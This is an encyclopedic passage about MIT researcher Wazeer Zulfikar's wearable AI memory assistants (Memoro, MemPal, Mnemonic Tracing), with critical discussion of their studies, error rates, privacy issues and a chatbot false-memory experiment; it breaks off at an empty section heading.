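# Wazeer Zulfikar and his research on AI and human memory

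## Education, engineering work and the MIT research group

Wazeer Zulfikar is a doctoral researcher at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He builds wearable AI assistants that help people remember, including Memoro, a headset that records its wearer's conversations and can supply a forgotten name a moment later. He also co-wrote a 2024 study with five others in which a chatbot, playing a police interviewer, led people who had just watched a video of a robbery to remember things that were not in it.

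Both pieces of work bear on how using an AI system to remember affects a person's memory. An assistant can fill a gap in memory, but it can also fill it wrongly, and someone who has forgotten the truth is unlikely to notice. The question now also matters commercially. Gabriel Kreiman, whose laboratory at Harvard Medical School studied how the brain forms memories, founded the company Engramme because he thought that augmenting human memory "at scale" required leaving academia, according to The Harvard Independent's *Harvard's Gabriel Kreiman Thinks Artificial Intelligence Can Fix What the Brain Gets Wrong*.

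### Memory aids and memory errors

Zulfikar's systems deal with episodic memory. In his master's thesis, *AI Interfaces for Augmenting Episodic Memory*, Zulfikar (2024) defines it as the memory of personal experiences, such as what a friend said over lunch, as opposed to facts such as the capital of Peru. He links trouble retrieving these memories to poor sleep, aging, dementia and fragmented attention. The trouble can be momentary, as when a person forgets an earlier meeting in the middle of a conversation. It can also arise when people need to recall several events together to reminisce or make a decision.

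Memory augmentation is the use of a device or program to help a person store or retrieve what they would otherwise forget. A simple example is a phone alarm that reminds someone to take a pill at eight o'clock. In *Remembering through lifelogging*, a survey of the field, Harvey, Langheinrich and Ward start with the diaries, photos, alarms and calendars that people already use, and ask whether technology could go beyond reminders and improve the capacity of memory itself. This is a more ambitious goal, because a calendar stores an appointment without improving its owner's memory.

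The survey presents an opportunity in lifelogging, the continuous recording of a person's daily life in sound, images or other signals for later search. Someone who wears a small camera all day and checks the footage in the evening to see where she put her keys is lifelogging. Finding something in the recordings is harder than making them. For *Personal long-term memory aids* (2005), a doctoral thesis from the same MIT Media Lab program that Zulfikar later joined, the researcher recorded events in his life for two and a half years and also tested how well people could find answers in long recordings. They typically found them within minutes, whereas listening again would have taken hours. They did better when they could remember roughly when the event had happened, so they were relying partly on their own memory.

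A search that takes a few minutes is fast enough for someone at a desk but too slow for someone in mid-conversation. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to interpret and produce language, can make the search faster because they match meanings as well as words. Given the request "that bakery guy", an LLM can find a note reading "Paul sells bread at the Saturday market", though the two share no words. In *Memoro*, Zulfikar, Chan and Maes (2024) use an LLM both to search stored memories by meaning and to infer from the conversation what the wearer is trying to recall. In their example, two people are talking about a chief executive they once met at a conference, and the headset supplies the surname.

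All of this helps only if what a person remembers is true. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. A man may remember his aunt at a wedding she missed, perhaps because he has seen pictures of her at another one. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reported the robbery experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They credit the early psychologist Bartlett with an idea that helps explain such errors: people reconstruct the past when they remember it, and their attitudes, expectations and culture shape the reconstruction.

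Other people can also shape a person's memory. In the misinformation effect, misleading information encountered after an event changes how a person remembers it. For example, if guests at a dinner drank only white wine, one might ask another the next day whether the red was too warm. A week later, the second guest may remember a bottle of red on the table.

Suggestion can also create a memory of an entire event. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Scoboria and others that pooled eight published studies, with 423 participants in all, in which researchers tried to implant a memory of an invented event. About 30 percent of the participants formed a false memory, and another 23 percent accepted the event to some degree. The false-memory rate rose to 46 percent when the suggestion included details about the participant's own life and a request to imagine the scene, without a photograph of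 the event. The experimenters were deliberately pressing participants, so these rates do not show how often ordinary conversation creates false memories. True and false memories produce very similar neural signals, so a brain scan cannot settle a doubtful case. A person who holds a false memory has little except outside evidence to check it against, which is a good reason to carry a recorder but an equally good reason to worry about one that answers incorrectly.

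### Education and engineering work

Zulfikar holds a degree from the Goa campus of BITS Pilani, an Indian technical university. His earliest public engineering work was two projects for Google Summer of Code, a program that pays newcomers to write open-source software under experienced mentors.

In his 2017 project, *Native R API for Tensorflow*, Zulfikar proposed wrapping TensorFlow's existing C interface so that R programs could call the library directly. R, a programming language many statisticians use, had no high-level way of designing neural networks, while TensorFlow, an open-source library, gave Python programmers one. Krishna Sankar and Tomasz Melcer mentored him, and the R Project for Statistical Computing hosted the project.

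The following year he moved to brain imaging, hosted this time by the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility, which promotes data sharing among neuroscientists. Google Summer of Code's *Advancing global collaborative brain research* lists his "MRI Defacing Detector" among the successful projects of 2018. Magnetic resonance imaging is expensive, so laboratories often publish their scans for others to reuse. But a head scan can show enough of the face to identify the patient, so researchers remove the face before they release the file. A detector can find the scans where someone forgot to do this. A headset that records conversations all day poses a harder version of the same privacy problem, since its recordings are useful but can also identify the people in them.

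Zulfikar completed a Master of Science in MIT's Program in Media Arts and Sciences in May 2024, with Pattie Maes as his adviser. His thesis covers Memoro and a second system, Resonance, a web-based journal that uses people's past experiences to suggest things they might do and look forward to. He evaluated Memoro with an in-person study and Resonance with an online study that followed its users over time. Memoro received an honorable mention at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. According to MIT Media Lab's *Memoro*, the system also received an honorable mention in the student category of Fast Company magazine's 2024 World Changing Ideas awards.

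He has not finished his doctorate. His MIT Media Lab profile page, *Wazeer Zulfikar*, still lists him as a graduate student in the Fluid Interfaces group. During his doctoral years he has also worked on machine learning and design at Google DeepMind and Samsung. The same page credits him with five patents in wearables, machine learning and computer vision. It doesn't give the patents' titles or the dates of the industry jobs, so it would be a guess to connect either with his memory research. His publications show a similar mix of interests, appearing at conferences on how people use computers (CHI and IUI), machine learning and AI in general (NeurIPS and AAAI), and language processing (ACL).

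### The Fluid Interfaces group and its collaborators

Pattie Maes, Professor of Media Technology at MIT, heads Fluid Interfaces. The group worked on other interfaces before memory assistants. An older statement of its aims, MIT Media Lab's *Fluid Interfaces*, is mostly about making everyday objects and rooms respond to people's attention and actions. The group's projects at the time included a computer-assisted airbrush. Reviewed's *7 Futuristic Interfaces from MIT's Media Lab*, a press article from that period, features augmented-reality doorknobs and quotes the group's goal of interfaces that are a "more natural extension of our minds, bodies and behavior".

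The group has since given the mind higher priority. Zulfikar and Maes are both listed as members on MIT Media Lab's *Theme* page for attention, memory and learning, and again under human-AI interaction. A wearable memory assistant fits both headings. It also suits the group, which has shifted its interest from responsive rooms to responsive headsets. Memory loss in old age gives the work some urgency. Members of the group developed MemPal, a voice-based assistant for older adults. In an MIT Media Lab article about it, *AI assistive technology offers potential to support older adults with independent living*, the researchers say one third of older people experience memory loss.

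Maes is a co-author of Memoro, of Resonance and of the robbery experiment. After her, Zulfikar's most frequent co-author is Samantha Chan, a researcher in human-computer interaction. On Memoro, Zulfikar is first author and Chan second. Others led the robbery experiment, on which Chan is first author, sharing equal credit with Pat Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri, and Zulfikar is fourth. Maes, Chan and Zulfikar, three of the experiment's six authors, had built a memory assistant together, so its warning about AI and false memory did not come from opponents of such assistants.

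Pataranutaporn's field is human-AI interaction. He is now an Assistant Professor of Media Arts and Sciences, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Theme* page for that field, so he teaches in the program where Zulfikar is a student.

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is the experiment's only author from outside MIT. Her research with colleagues made false memory a major subject in psychology and affected how courts regard eyewitnesses. Her earlier studies of misleading questions were the model for the chatbot's interview. Her knowledge of how a question can alter what a witness remembers complemented the MIT authors' ability to build a conversational system.

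A partly different team worked on *Resonance* (Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the observation that people draw on past experience when they imagine the future, and that this ability plays a crucial role in mental health. Co-author Rosalind Picard, whom the MIT Media Lab lists as a professor of health sciences and technology, is known for founding affective computing, the study of machines that recognize and respond to emotion. Another co-author, Jocelyn Shen, also worked with Zulfikar on EmpathicStories++, a dataset for studying how people empathize with one another's personal experiences.

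### Stated aims

Zulfikar's MIT profile opens with "What do you want to remember better? Why?" and describes his purpose as shaping how wearable AI can augment memory to "improve agency while preserving autonomy". The page does not define agency or autonomy. Ordinarily, agency means the power to do what one sets out to do, and autonomy means making one's own decisions. For example, a headset that supplies a colleague's name improves the wearer's agency by letting them continue a conversation that would have stalled.

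Autonomy is harder to secure, and it can conflict with reducing effort. An assistant that works out more for itself demands less effort from the wearer, but it also decides more often which part of the past is relevant. In one Memoro setting, the system infers the question, but only after the wearer presses a button, so the wearer still decides whether to ask. Memoro's second version also picks commitments out of the wearer's speech and issues unprompted reminders about them. Whether that preserves autonomy, the goal named on the profile, depends on how much of the choosing people mind giving up.

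Descriptions of Zulfikar's work vary in emphasis with the audience. Menus of Change's speaker biography, *Wazeer Zulfikar*, says he works on how technology can "extend human memory and cognition". It adds mental well-being and accessibility to his interests and omits autonomy, though the omission may not mean much because such biographies are short.

The master's thesis is the longest text under Zulfikar's name alone. In its abstract, he argues that AI systems can enrich everyday life only if their interfaces fit seamlessly into human behavior. He describes Memoro as an attempt to give concise suggestions with minimal disruption to the wearer's main task. From this design perspective, an aid that interrupts the activity it was meant to help with has failed, even if its answer is accurate. He still writes "we", as is usual for group work. His other published views appear mainly in co-authored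 papers, whose conclusions belong to all the authors.

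## Memoro: a wearable assistant that recalls conversations

Memoro is named after the Latin for "I remember". Zulfikar and colleagues designed it for conversation, where memory lapses are most common and a device can easily get in the way. To limit disruption, they wanted the wearer to make only a short request and the system to return only the information needed to fill the gap in memory.

The idea of a wearable that looks things up existed at the Media Lab long before Memoro. *The wearable remembrance agent* (Rhodes, 1997) describes a program that ran continuously and offered notes relevant to the wearer's surroundings, and Maes later wrote with Rhodes about similar systems. Zulfikar and colleagues instead designed Memoro to wait for the wearer to press a button, partly because earlier research had found that most people in a conversation preferred suggestions on demand.

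### How Memoro stores and finds speech

The headset's microphone picks up both the wearer and the other speaker, and Google's speech recognition service transcribes their speech. A buffer holds the latest 75 characters, about a dozen words, as the current context of the conversation. As new words arrive, older ones drop out of the buffer, and Memoro saves them in blocks, each with its start time.

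With each block, Memoro saves an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small language model produces these lists and gives similar ones to sentences with similar meanings. To compare two lists, the program treats each as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with lists of only two numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.

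When the wearer asks a question, Memoro computes an embedding of the question and the current context together, then finds the ten stored blocks closest in meaning. It sorts these by time and passes them to an LLM along with the question and context. This method, in which an LLM answers from retrieved text, is called retrieval-augmented generation. Memoro instructs the LLM to say it does not know if the retrieved text has no answer. In a second step, the LLM cuts the answer to the fewest words and drops anything already in the conversation. A synthetic voice reads the result through the bone-conduction headset, which carries sound through the skull and leaves the ears free to hear the other speaker.

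The paper illustrates this with a shopping trip. Someone asks the wearer to "get eggs, bread and 6 bananas". Two hours later, the wearer tells a supermarket attendant "I have bought eggs and bread" and cannot remember the rest. In Query Mode, the wearer holds down the button and asks, "What was the third thing?" The question is unclear on its own, but the buffer still contains the remark about eggs and bread, so the search can find the earlier request, and the headset plays "Bananas".

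In an example of Queryless Mode, the wearer says "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy" and presses the button once. An additional LLM step infers the unspoken question from the buffer: "What else to buy at the supermarket apart from egg and bread?" The search then runs as before, and the wearer hears "Bananas" in time to finish the sentence. The request was for six bananas, but the short answer leaves out the number, and the wearer could ask for it only if they remembered that there was one.

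The LLM was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave developers until January 4, 2024 to replace it, and the paper appeared that May. A current model would probably infer the wearer's question far more reliably, so the study's error rates describe an early system. The findings about manners and trust depend less on the model.

### The laboratory study

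Twenty people aged 18 to 32 tried the system at the laboratory. They listened to fictional people introduce themselves for about two minutes each, with far more detail than a listener could easily retain. One of them, William, a software engineer in Austin, gave details such as his children's ages and hobbies, the names of his two apps and his favorite authors. After a math task to clear their short-term memory, participants talked about the person with a researcher, who, for instance, mentioned that William's birthday was coming up and asked which authors he liked.

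Each participant did this four times, with a different fictional person each time. They had no system in one round, used Query Mode in another, and used Queryless Mode in a third. In the remaining round they used a baseline, an LLM that searched the same memories but needed a complete question and gave full-length answers.

| Condition | Mean answer length (characters) | Correct | "Don't know" | Wrong | Recall confidence (0–100) | First choice of |
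|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | – | – | – | 43.1 | 4 |
| Baseline | 115.4 | 80.3% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 75.4 | 1 |
| Query Mode | 16.6 | 84.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 80.0 | 5 |
| Queryless Mode | 21.1 | 70.7% | 0.7% | 23.5% | 77.1 | 10 |

Speech recognition errors account for most of the remaining answers.

Query Mode's answers were 85 percent shorter than the baseline's. At an ordinary speaking pace, they would take about one second to hear instead of eight. One participant complained that the baseline went on for a long time and could not be stopped. On a standard usability scale, where the average system scores 68 out of 100, Query Mode scored 80.0 and the baseline 68.75.

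It is less clear that Query Mode was more accurate. The "don't know" replies in the table were also correct, because the stored memories lacked the answer. Counting them as successes puts the baseline at 92.0 percent and Query Mode at 90.0 percent. The baseline gave about three wrong answers in 102 uses and Query Mode about ten in 150, which is too few to rank the two. We can reasonably conclude that the short answers reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, but not that they improved it.

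Queryless Mode was wrong in about 33 of its 140 uses, mainly because it inferred the wrong question. One participant had said that William's favorite authors were Neil Gaiman and Ursula, and wanted Ursula's last name. The system instead inferred "What are William Thompson's hobbies and interests?" Despite its instruction to admit ignorance, it almost never replied that it did not know, presumably because the memories usually contained an answer to the question it had inferred, even when the wearer wanted to ask something else.

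Zulfikar and colleagues report that participants could recognize wrong answers and ask again. This is easy when the answer is absurd, as when the baseline was asked what William teaches his children and described someone's train journey. It is harder in one of the paper's examples of Queryless Mode, where a participant was describing the house of Emily, a fictional architect, and the answer included "blue windows". The windows are black in the script. The question that the system inferred already had the wrong color, and the example does not show whether the LLM or the participant introduced it. The answer reinforced the mistake, and a person who had forgotten the color would have no reason to doubt it.

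Even so, half the participants liked Queryless Mode best, mostly because it took less effort and interrupted the conversation less. One thought it rude to question a device while talking to someone. Another preferred Query Mode because the other person could tell that the participant was consulting something. But misremembering a fictional architect's windows had no consequences for the participants, and people might choose differently if they were trying to remember a dose of medicine.

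### What the confidence ratings measure

Participants' confidence in what they remembered was about 37 points higher with Query Mode than with no system. The baseline alone raised it by 32 points, so most of the gain came from having searchable memories, and at most five points came from Memoro's use of context and its short answers. Those features did more to make recall easier. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the difficulty of recalling details at 65.4 without a system, 40.7 with the baseline and 26.8 with Query Mode.

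These are all self-ratings. The researchers checked the system's answers but did not score what participants then told the interviewer. Zulfikar and colleagues defend using self-ratings by citing research in which people who trusted their memory more also tended to do better on memory tests. But participants wearing the headset were partly rating the headset, not just their own memory. They were almost as confident with Queryless Mode as with Query Mode, though Queryless Mode gave wrong answers more than three times as often. The study also did not test participants without the headset afterwards, so it cannot show whether Memoro strengthened or weakened their own memory.

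The paper's claim that Memoro preserved the quality of conversation needs qualifying too. The researchers found no significant differences in attention, concentration, eye contact or how relaxed participants felt. However, participants rated how naturally they had behaved at 5.75 out of 7 without a system and between 4.25 and 4.55 with the three systems. The differences in concentration and eye contact were also close to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.066 and p = 0.072), and a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest effect. Query Mode had the best average rating for how polite the device was to use, but at 3.70 it was still below the midpoint of the scale.

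### Invented answers, bystanders and altered memories

Zulfikar and colleagues warn that an LLM can invent answers not found in the stored memories, and that the memories can conflict with each other. They suggest organizing the memories into a map of facts and the links between them.

Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, propose a different remedy. Their assistant adopts Memoro's short questions and answers, but shows each answer with the conversation it came from so users can check it. Someone who heard "blue windows" could look up the original sentence. REMORA must also refuse to answer when it has no supporting record. Memoro's instructions call for such refusals too, and its study counts them, although Jawaid and colleagues mistakenly mark them as unreported when comparing the two systems. They correctly note that Memoro does not show its sources. They have yet to measure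 how often REMORA's answers match the evidence or its refusals are justified, so its advantage is still theoretical.

Showing the source helps only if the transcript is accurate. Jawaid and colleagues tested their speech recognition on public recordings and found that its error rate rose from 5.7 percent to 10.6 percent under heavy noise. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones, so the text still read smoothly. In Memoro's study, the system's memory held only scripted introductions, which are a much easier test than months of talk in kitchens and cafés.

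With a larger store, Memoro would probably also answer questions such as "What did she say yesterday?" poorly. It searches by meaning, and this question has almost no topic to match. Memoro sorts memories by recording time only after it has found them. REMORA's search takes account of who spoke and when, as well as meaning.

Continuous recording also affects everyone within earshot. In the 2024 study, Zulfikar and colleagues assumed that all parties had agreed to it. They note that recording people without their knowledge is illegal in some places and that bystanders have a claim to privacy. They suggest saving notes instead of full transcripts, letting people opt in or out, and erasing material on request. The prototype did none of this. It kept its transcripts on the wearer's device, but it sent speech, including other people's, to Google for transcription and sent the passages it retrieved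 to OpenAI to generate an answer.

Erasing a memory is difficult because its embedding and other traces must also be deleted. An early version of REMORA spread its records over three databases, and a deletion that failed in one could leave the memory retrievable, so Jawaid and colleagues moved everything into a single database.

The wearer's own memory may be at risk even if every answer is correct. Zulfikar and colleagues cite a 1994 study by the psychologists Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork, which found that recalling some things strengthens memory of them but weakens memory of others that are not recalled. They warn that a memory assistant could alter memories in this way by retrieving them. For example, if a headset keeps supplying the surname of someone the wearer met at a conference, the surname may become easier to remember while the conversation fades. The Memoro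 study did not test for this effect, or for whether an AI system can plant false details, which the robbery experiment examined.

### Memoro V2 in daily life

Memoro won its two awards in the year the laboratory paper was published. According to MIT Media Lab's *Memoro and App Inventor Foundation named among Fast Company's World Changing Ideas*, Fast Company received more than 1,300 applications that year and judged them on impact, design, scalability and ingenuity. The awards recognized a promising idea but did not show whether people would want to use it in daily life. The paper called for longer studies outside the laboratory, including with older people.

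On the project page for Memoro V2, the next version, Zulfikar and colleagues describe a survey of 100 older adults that led them to add end-of-day summaries and reminders of commitments the wearer has made aloud. Ten people aged 60 to 86 then wore the system for ten days. It recorded over 140 hours of speech, and participants used its memory functions more than 460 times. That is about 1.4 hours of speech and 4.6 uses per person per day. Participants tended to plan in the morning, get help during the day and review at night. Some prepared for sensitive conversations or examined how they communicated with others.

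The figures suggest that the system was useful, but an average can hide large differences between ten people. Zulfikar and colleagues list only the 2024 paper among the project's publications, so readers have to rely on the page's short summary of the field study, which does not explain what counts as an interaction or how much each person's use varied.

The page's main conclusion is that older adults come to see continuous recording as "integral" instead of "intrusive" when it gives them immediate and repeated benefits. This is plausible, but the reported evidence does not establish it. People who agree to wear a recorder for ten days may mind recording less than others do, and they may get used to a headset whether or not it helps them. A comparison group that wore a recorder without the assistant would help separate usefulness from habit, but the page reports none. It also describes only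 the wearers' feelings, although the people they spoke to may have felt differently.

Other research suggests that whether people accept such assistants depends on control as well as usefulness. Jawaid and colleagues surveyed 50 people and found that 92 percent were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 64 percent answered yes or maybe to an assistant that listened with consent. In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a study of a voice-based memory companion for older adults, the 20 participants gave some of their highest ratings to the features for managing stored memories and reviewing past conversations.

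An assistant's usefulness may itself raise a concern. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed people storyboards of AI agents in the home, and healthy older adults worried that accepting one might increase their risk of dementia. For someone with that fear, an assistant would be more alarming the more integral it became to daily life. Participants already in early cognitive decline felt they were becoming a burden on their caregivers and wanted agents that could ease it.

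Daily summaries can also upset people without getting any facts wrong. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), researchers sent an older woman AI summaries of her days, based on sensor data, for three months. At first she complained that they were inaccurate. When the researchers reviewed them with her, they found few errors, but the wording had given her the impression that she "did nothing" all day. Memoro V2 could have a similar problem because it summarizes conversations, so an afternoon of gardening alone would barely appear in its summaries.

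V2's reminders also bring the project closer to the unprompted help that Rhodes described in 1997. *Memento* (2026), a study of an augmented-reality assistant, makes a case for offering more of this help. Of the 196 memories its participants saw over several days, 135 appeared without a new request, and one participant liked not having to set anything up. Jawaid and colleagues are more cautious, because a mistaken suggestion can interrupt a conversation that was going well. REMORA is meant to stay silent unless it can infer a clear need, find supporting evidence and avoid revealing something private. The results for Queryless Mode support that caution, since the mode was wrong almost a quarter of the time even when the wearer chose when to ask.

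## Other memory aids, from MemPal to Mnemonic Tracing

Memoro stores only what people say, so it can't help someone find her keys if she didn't mention where she put them. MemPal, a wearable assistant for older adults, records what the wearer does. Natasha Maniar led the project, and Zulfikar is the third of six authors. In *MemPal*, Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) chose finding lost objects as the assistant's first task after interviewing neurologists, caregivers and people with memory decline, and reading online forums. One caregiver described a mother-in-law who kept missing her purse, felt sure someone had stolen it and ransacked her room all night, when the purse was in the closet.

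### From camera frame to answer

The wearer hangs an iPhone with a very wide lens around the neck, tilted toward the hands, and puts on a bone-conduction headset like Memoro's. To set up the system, the wearer walks through the home for one to five minutes, naming each room aloud. The program turns frames from this tour into embeddings, as Memoro does with text, and records which rooms are next to each other.

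To locate the wearer later, the program compares each new frame with those from the tour and picks the room that appears most often among the 11 closest matches, giving closer ones more weight. If that room does not adjoin the previous one, it keeps the previous room. This stops the wearer from seeming to jump from bathroom to kitchen, though it could also prolong an earlier mistake.

For example, one participant put a ring away in the bedroom at 13:18. When a detector picked up a hand in view, the program tiled nine successive frames into a single picture and sent it to GPT-4V, an early multimodal LLM (one that handles images as well as text). The model named the object in the hand, described the background and wrote a caption: "The individual is placing a ring on a wooden jewelry box." MemPal saved the text in a diary with the time and the room.

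Later the participant asked, "Hi Pal, where is my ring?" A second LLM classified this as a question about an object and extracted the word "ring". The program found the latest diary entry for a ring and used it to fill in a standard sentence. The participant heard that the ring was in the bedroom, near a figurine, a mirror and a wall. If no entry has the exact name, the program searches by meaning instead.

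The answer left out the jewelry box, the exact spot recorded in the diary, because the standard sentence includes only the room and the background. The wearer has to ask a follow-up question to get the most useful detail. Relying on the latest entry can also fail, because if the model later mistakes something else for the ring, the system uses that entry instead of the correct one.

### Looking for twenty objects at home

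Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 tried MemPal in their own homes. Eight had normal cognition, four felt that their memory was declining and three had mild cognitive impairment. Each wore the camera while putting away 20 common objects such as keys, glasses and a remote control, half of them out of sight. About 40 minutes later, a researcher named the objects one at a time and allowed three minutes to find each. Participants looked for about a third of the objects without help and about a third with MemPal's spoken answers. For the rest, a laptop showed them a picture of where the camera had last recorded the object.

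| Measure | No aid | MemPal | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found within three minutes | 81% | 97% | 95% |
| Rooms searched per object | 1.93 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Difficulty of recalling the place (1–7) | 3.93 | 2.87 | 2.07 |
| Confidence of finding the object (1–7) | 4.87 | 5.27 | 5.87 |

The first two rows exclude trials in which the system gave a wrong answer or picture, because Maniar and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of correct help. But people using the system at home would also get wrong answers, and 28 percent of MemPal's answers were wrong. With all trials included, the difference in success between MemPal and no aid just missed significance (p = 0.054). The researchers do not give the success rate for that analysis. If a wrong answer left people to search unaided, the rate would be about 93 percent, or lower if wrong answers sent them to the wrong room.

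The drop in rooms searched is better supported, because it stayed significant with every trial included (p = 0.007). Maniar and colleagues also describe it as a shorter search time, but they counted rooms, not minutes, and the time spent in each room can vary. The differences in confidence between pairs of conditions were not significant, unlike the large gains that Memoro's users reported.

Participants did well without help partly because they had hidden the objects themselves less than an hour before. After a week they would probably remember less and gain more from a correct answer. The researchers considered leaving days between hiding and searching, but decided that too many other things could then affect the result.

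MemPal's accuracy varied greatly from home to home. It was right every time for three participants, but only 29 and 33 percent of the time for two others. Those two and one other participant declined to fill in the usability questionnaire because they thought the system was at too early a stage. The average usability score of 69.4, slightly above the usual 68, therefore excludes the two participants for whom MemPal was least accurate.

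Among those who answered, people with better scores on a cognitive test rated usability lower. Maniar and colleagues interpret this to mean that people with memory problems find the system more useful. Twelve questionnaires are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since ratings of the object finder's helpfulness had almost no relation to the test scores.

One participant called the system "so phenomenal and easy to use". Others found the camera bulky or had to repeat the word "Pal" before the system responded. Several wanted more exact answers, such as which drawer to open. A few said that wearing the camera made them more conscious of where they put things, which may have improved their memory even without MemPal's answers. An object also has to be in the camera's view for MemPal to find it, and people who put things down absentmindedly are the least likely to hold them up to the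 camera.

Newer models would probably confuse fewer objects than GPT-4V did, but they still depend on what the camera captures. *ItemCompass* (Cheung, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended MemPal's approach with camera glasses that send their images to a computer in the home instead of an outside company. It detected about half of very small items, such as keys and earphones, from 1.5 meters but only 7 percent from 3 meters, because the camera's resolution was too low. MemPal partly avoids this problem by focusing on objects in the wearer's hands, which are close to the lens, but it will miss keys that a spouse has moved.

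### Safety reminders and reports to caregivers

The home study formally tested only the object finder. MemPal's designers also built safety reminders, which the wearer or a caregiver can enter in an app and link to a room. When the camera detects that the wearer is in the kitchen, for example, the headset can ask, "Did you remember to turn the stove off?" An LLM checks the last two minutes of the diary to see whether the wearer has done the task, and the app records the result.

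Participants tried the reminders informally during a break. The system recognized the relevant activity in 28 of 33 cases across 11 people. Maniar and colleagues did not measure whether the reminders led anyone to turn off a stove or take a pill.

In MIT Media Lab's article on the project, the project lead also describes activity summaries for caregivers and reports that could help doctors spot dementia early. She writes that the home studies "actually proved its effectiveness", but the studies did not test the summaries or reports, and the evidence for the reminders is mostly anecdotal. One participant recalled leaving home with the stove on and later finding a fire truck outside, and she could see why a reminder would help.

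Mistakes here could do more harm than a wrong answer about a ring. One of the article's sample messages is "You already took your medicine an hour ago." If the camera had mistaken a vitamin for the medicine, the wearer might skip a dose.

An activity diary can help someone keep living at home, but sharing it also lets relatives monitor what she does there. Twelve of the 15 participants were comfortable sharing theirs with caregivers or doctors. One who was less sure did not want "constant monitoring" and said it depended on a person's cognition, though she thought her husband would need it if he lived alone.

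### Searching with the eyes

To use MemPal, a person must name the missing item, but one participant pointed out that people sometimes forget the name. *Mnemonic Tracing* (Zulfikar, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require words. People wearing eye-tracking glasses pictured an image they had seen and traced it with their gaze on a blank surface. A program then searched for the image that best matched the tracing.

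The method relies on gaze reinstatement, the tendency of the eyes to repeat earlier movements when a person pictures a scene. Someone remembering a photo with a dog at the lower left and a kite at the upper right may glance toward those places, even when facing a bare wall. Wynn, Shen and Ryan (2019), in *Eye Movements Actively Reinstate Spatiotemporal Mnemonic Content*, propose that these movements help people remember, because looking at the same places in roughly the same order brings back the details seen there.

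Later experiments complicate this account. In *Gaze patterns during visual mental imagery reflect part-based generation*, participants first looked at pictures either freely, with the whole picture visible, or piece by piece through a small moving window. When they later imagined the pictures, their eyes moved as in piece-by-piece viewing, regardless of how they had first seen them. The researchers conclude that people assemble a mental image from parts rather than replay the original viewing.

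Other evidence suggests that the movements do not always help. *Relational Gaze Transitions During Encoding Predict Episodic Recall of Naturalistic Scenes* (2026) deals with glances between related objects in a scene, such as a cup and the hand holding it. People who made more of these glances when first viewing a scene remembered more of it. Making them on a blank screen during recall did not predict how much they remembered.

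Hays, Holmqvist and Alexa (2019), in *I Can See What You Think*, had already used involuntary eye movements to identify which photo a person was imagining. Zulfikar and colleagues instead had people move their eyes deliberately. A search program can work with either kind of movement, provided the eyes land in roughly the right places.

Their program records where a person's eyes rest while looking at an image and makes an attention map with a blurred spot at each of those points. It makes another map from the tracing and ranks the stored images by how much their maps overlap with it. According to an accessibility website's summary of the paper by Zulfikar and colleagues, the score is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of attention that went to region i during viewing and tracing, respectively. The score ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical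 maps.

Suppose a person gave 90 percent of their attention to the left half of one photo and 10 percent to the right, and did the reverse for a second photo. If 80 percent of the tracing is on the left and 20 percent on the right, the first photo scores √(0.9 × 0.8) + √(0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.99. The second scores about 0.71, so the first ranks higher.

### What a search of thirty images can show

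Eleven people took part in the pilot study, which used 30 images of people, objects and places. Using the tracings, the program ranked the right image first in 30.5 percent of trials, against 3.3 percent by chance, and put it in the top three in 51.2 percent, against 10 percent by chance. It needed no training on the participants' data.

This does not show that the method could search a library of thousands of images. If 5 percent of the wrong images matched a typical tracing better than the right one did, that would be one or two images out of 30, and the right one would still make the top three. In a library of 3,000, it would be about 150, and the user would have to scroll past them all to reach the right one. The summary's figures already show accuracy falling as the number of candidates grows. With only five candidates, the program ranked the right image first in 53.2 percent of trials.

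Real photo libraries are also harder to search because they contain many similar pictures. An attention map records where someone looked but not what was there, so twenty portraits with a face in the middle could produce nearly the same map. Tracing might still help narrow a search that also uses a date or a place.

The conditions were also easier than those in daily life. Participants rested their chins on a support to keep their heads still, looked at each image for seven seconds, did another task for a minute and then traced the image for seven seconds. People usually want to find pictures they saw weeks or years ago. The program can also search only images that the person viewed while an eye tracker was running, which rules out almost every photo people own today.

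On the *Mnemonic Tracing* project page, Zulfikar reports that participants struggled to reproduce exact layouts and often shrank the scene. They also found recall slower than expected, although some called the experience "surprisingly mindful". He suggests uses in photo search, accessibility and forensics, such as remembering a face that a witness cannot describe. The current method would require the witness to have worn an eye tracker when they saw the face.

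People who reported more vivid mental imagery tended to get better results, which could limit who benefits. About 2 to 5 percent of people have aphantasia, an inability to form mental images voluntarily, according to *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*. They may have nothing to trace. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* raises the possibility that others picture things vividly but can't place the picture on a real surface.

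The link was weak, though, with a correlation of 0.25. Vividness accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in results, and a sample of 11 people is too small to show who would fail. Zulfikar and colleagues also propose tracing for people who cannot speak or use their hands. Whether it works for them depends on their mental imagery and how well they can control their eyes, and the study did not test this, because none of the participants had such a disability.

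### Resonance

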